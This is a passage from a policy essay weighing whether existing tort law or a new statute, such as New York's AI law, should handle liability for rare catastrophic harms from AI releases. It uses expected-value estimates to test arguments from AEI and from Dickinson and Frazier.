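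Nobody knows the true number, and a court would have to estimate it from almost no data. Existing law is also a poor fit. Negligence claims generally require an injury, and in this example nobody is ill. Even with a small injury, the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages would usually keep the award below ten times the compensation, so a $1 million injury would not support a $5 billion award. A legislature could create a civil penalty instead, but that would require a new statute. The statute would also have to require companies to report near misses, because the penalty would give them a strong reason to hide them.

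### What each side would have to show

Those who think existing law is enough would have to show that mass-casualty risk is small enough to leave largely outside the liability system, or that liability can influence a developer before the disaster. The value of a new statute depends on the probability of that disaster. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5 trillion in harm, a statute that cut the risk by 1% would be worth $50 million per release. At 1 in a million, it would be worth $50,000, which might not cover the legal advice. AEI gives no estimate of the probability, but if it is right that the possibility is tiny, its conclusion is reasonable even though liability would cover only 1% of the harm.

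AEI also claims that laws like New York's will probably cause more deaths than they prevent, by delaying useful inventions. That could be true of some laws. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 500,000 deaths amounts to 500 expected deaths, so a law that halved the risk would prevent 250 of them. If it also delayed by one month a medicine that saves 10,000 people a year, about 830 more people would die. When AEI wrote this in July 2025, New York's bill still banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. AEI would have to show that such a ban often delays models that save lives. The argument is much weaker against the final law, which lets a company publish its plan and release the model.

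Supporters of a new statute have to show that it would reduce the risk. The gap in liability gives developers too little financial reason to be careful, but officials may not know which precautions developers are neglecting. A law that lets each company write its own plan might not reduce the risk by even 1%. Statutes are also hard to change once passed, so supporters need a way to correct mistakes, such as an agency with the power and staff to do so.

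Courts can continue to handle defamation, fraud and car crashes, because they have plenty of cases to learn from and the defendants can often pay. Dickinson and Frazier allow an exception for systemic risks, which seems wide enough to include pandemics. They would want any such statute to be temporary, but developers will still be unable to pay for the damage from a pandemic when it expires.
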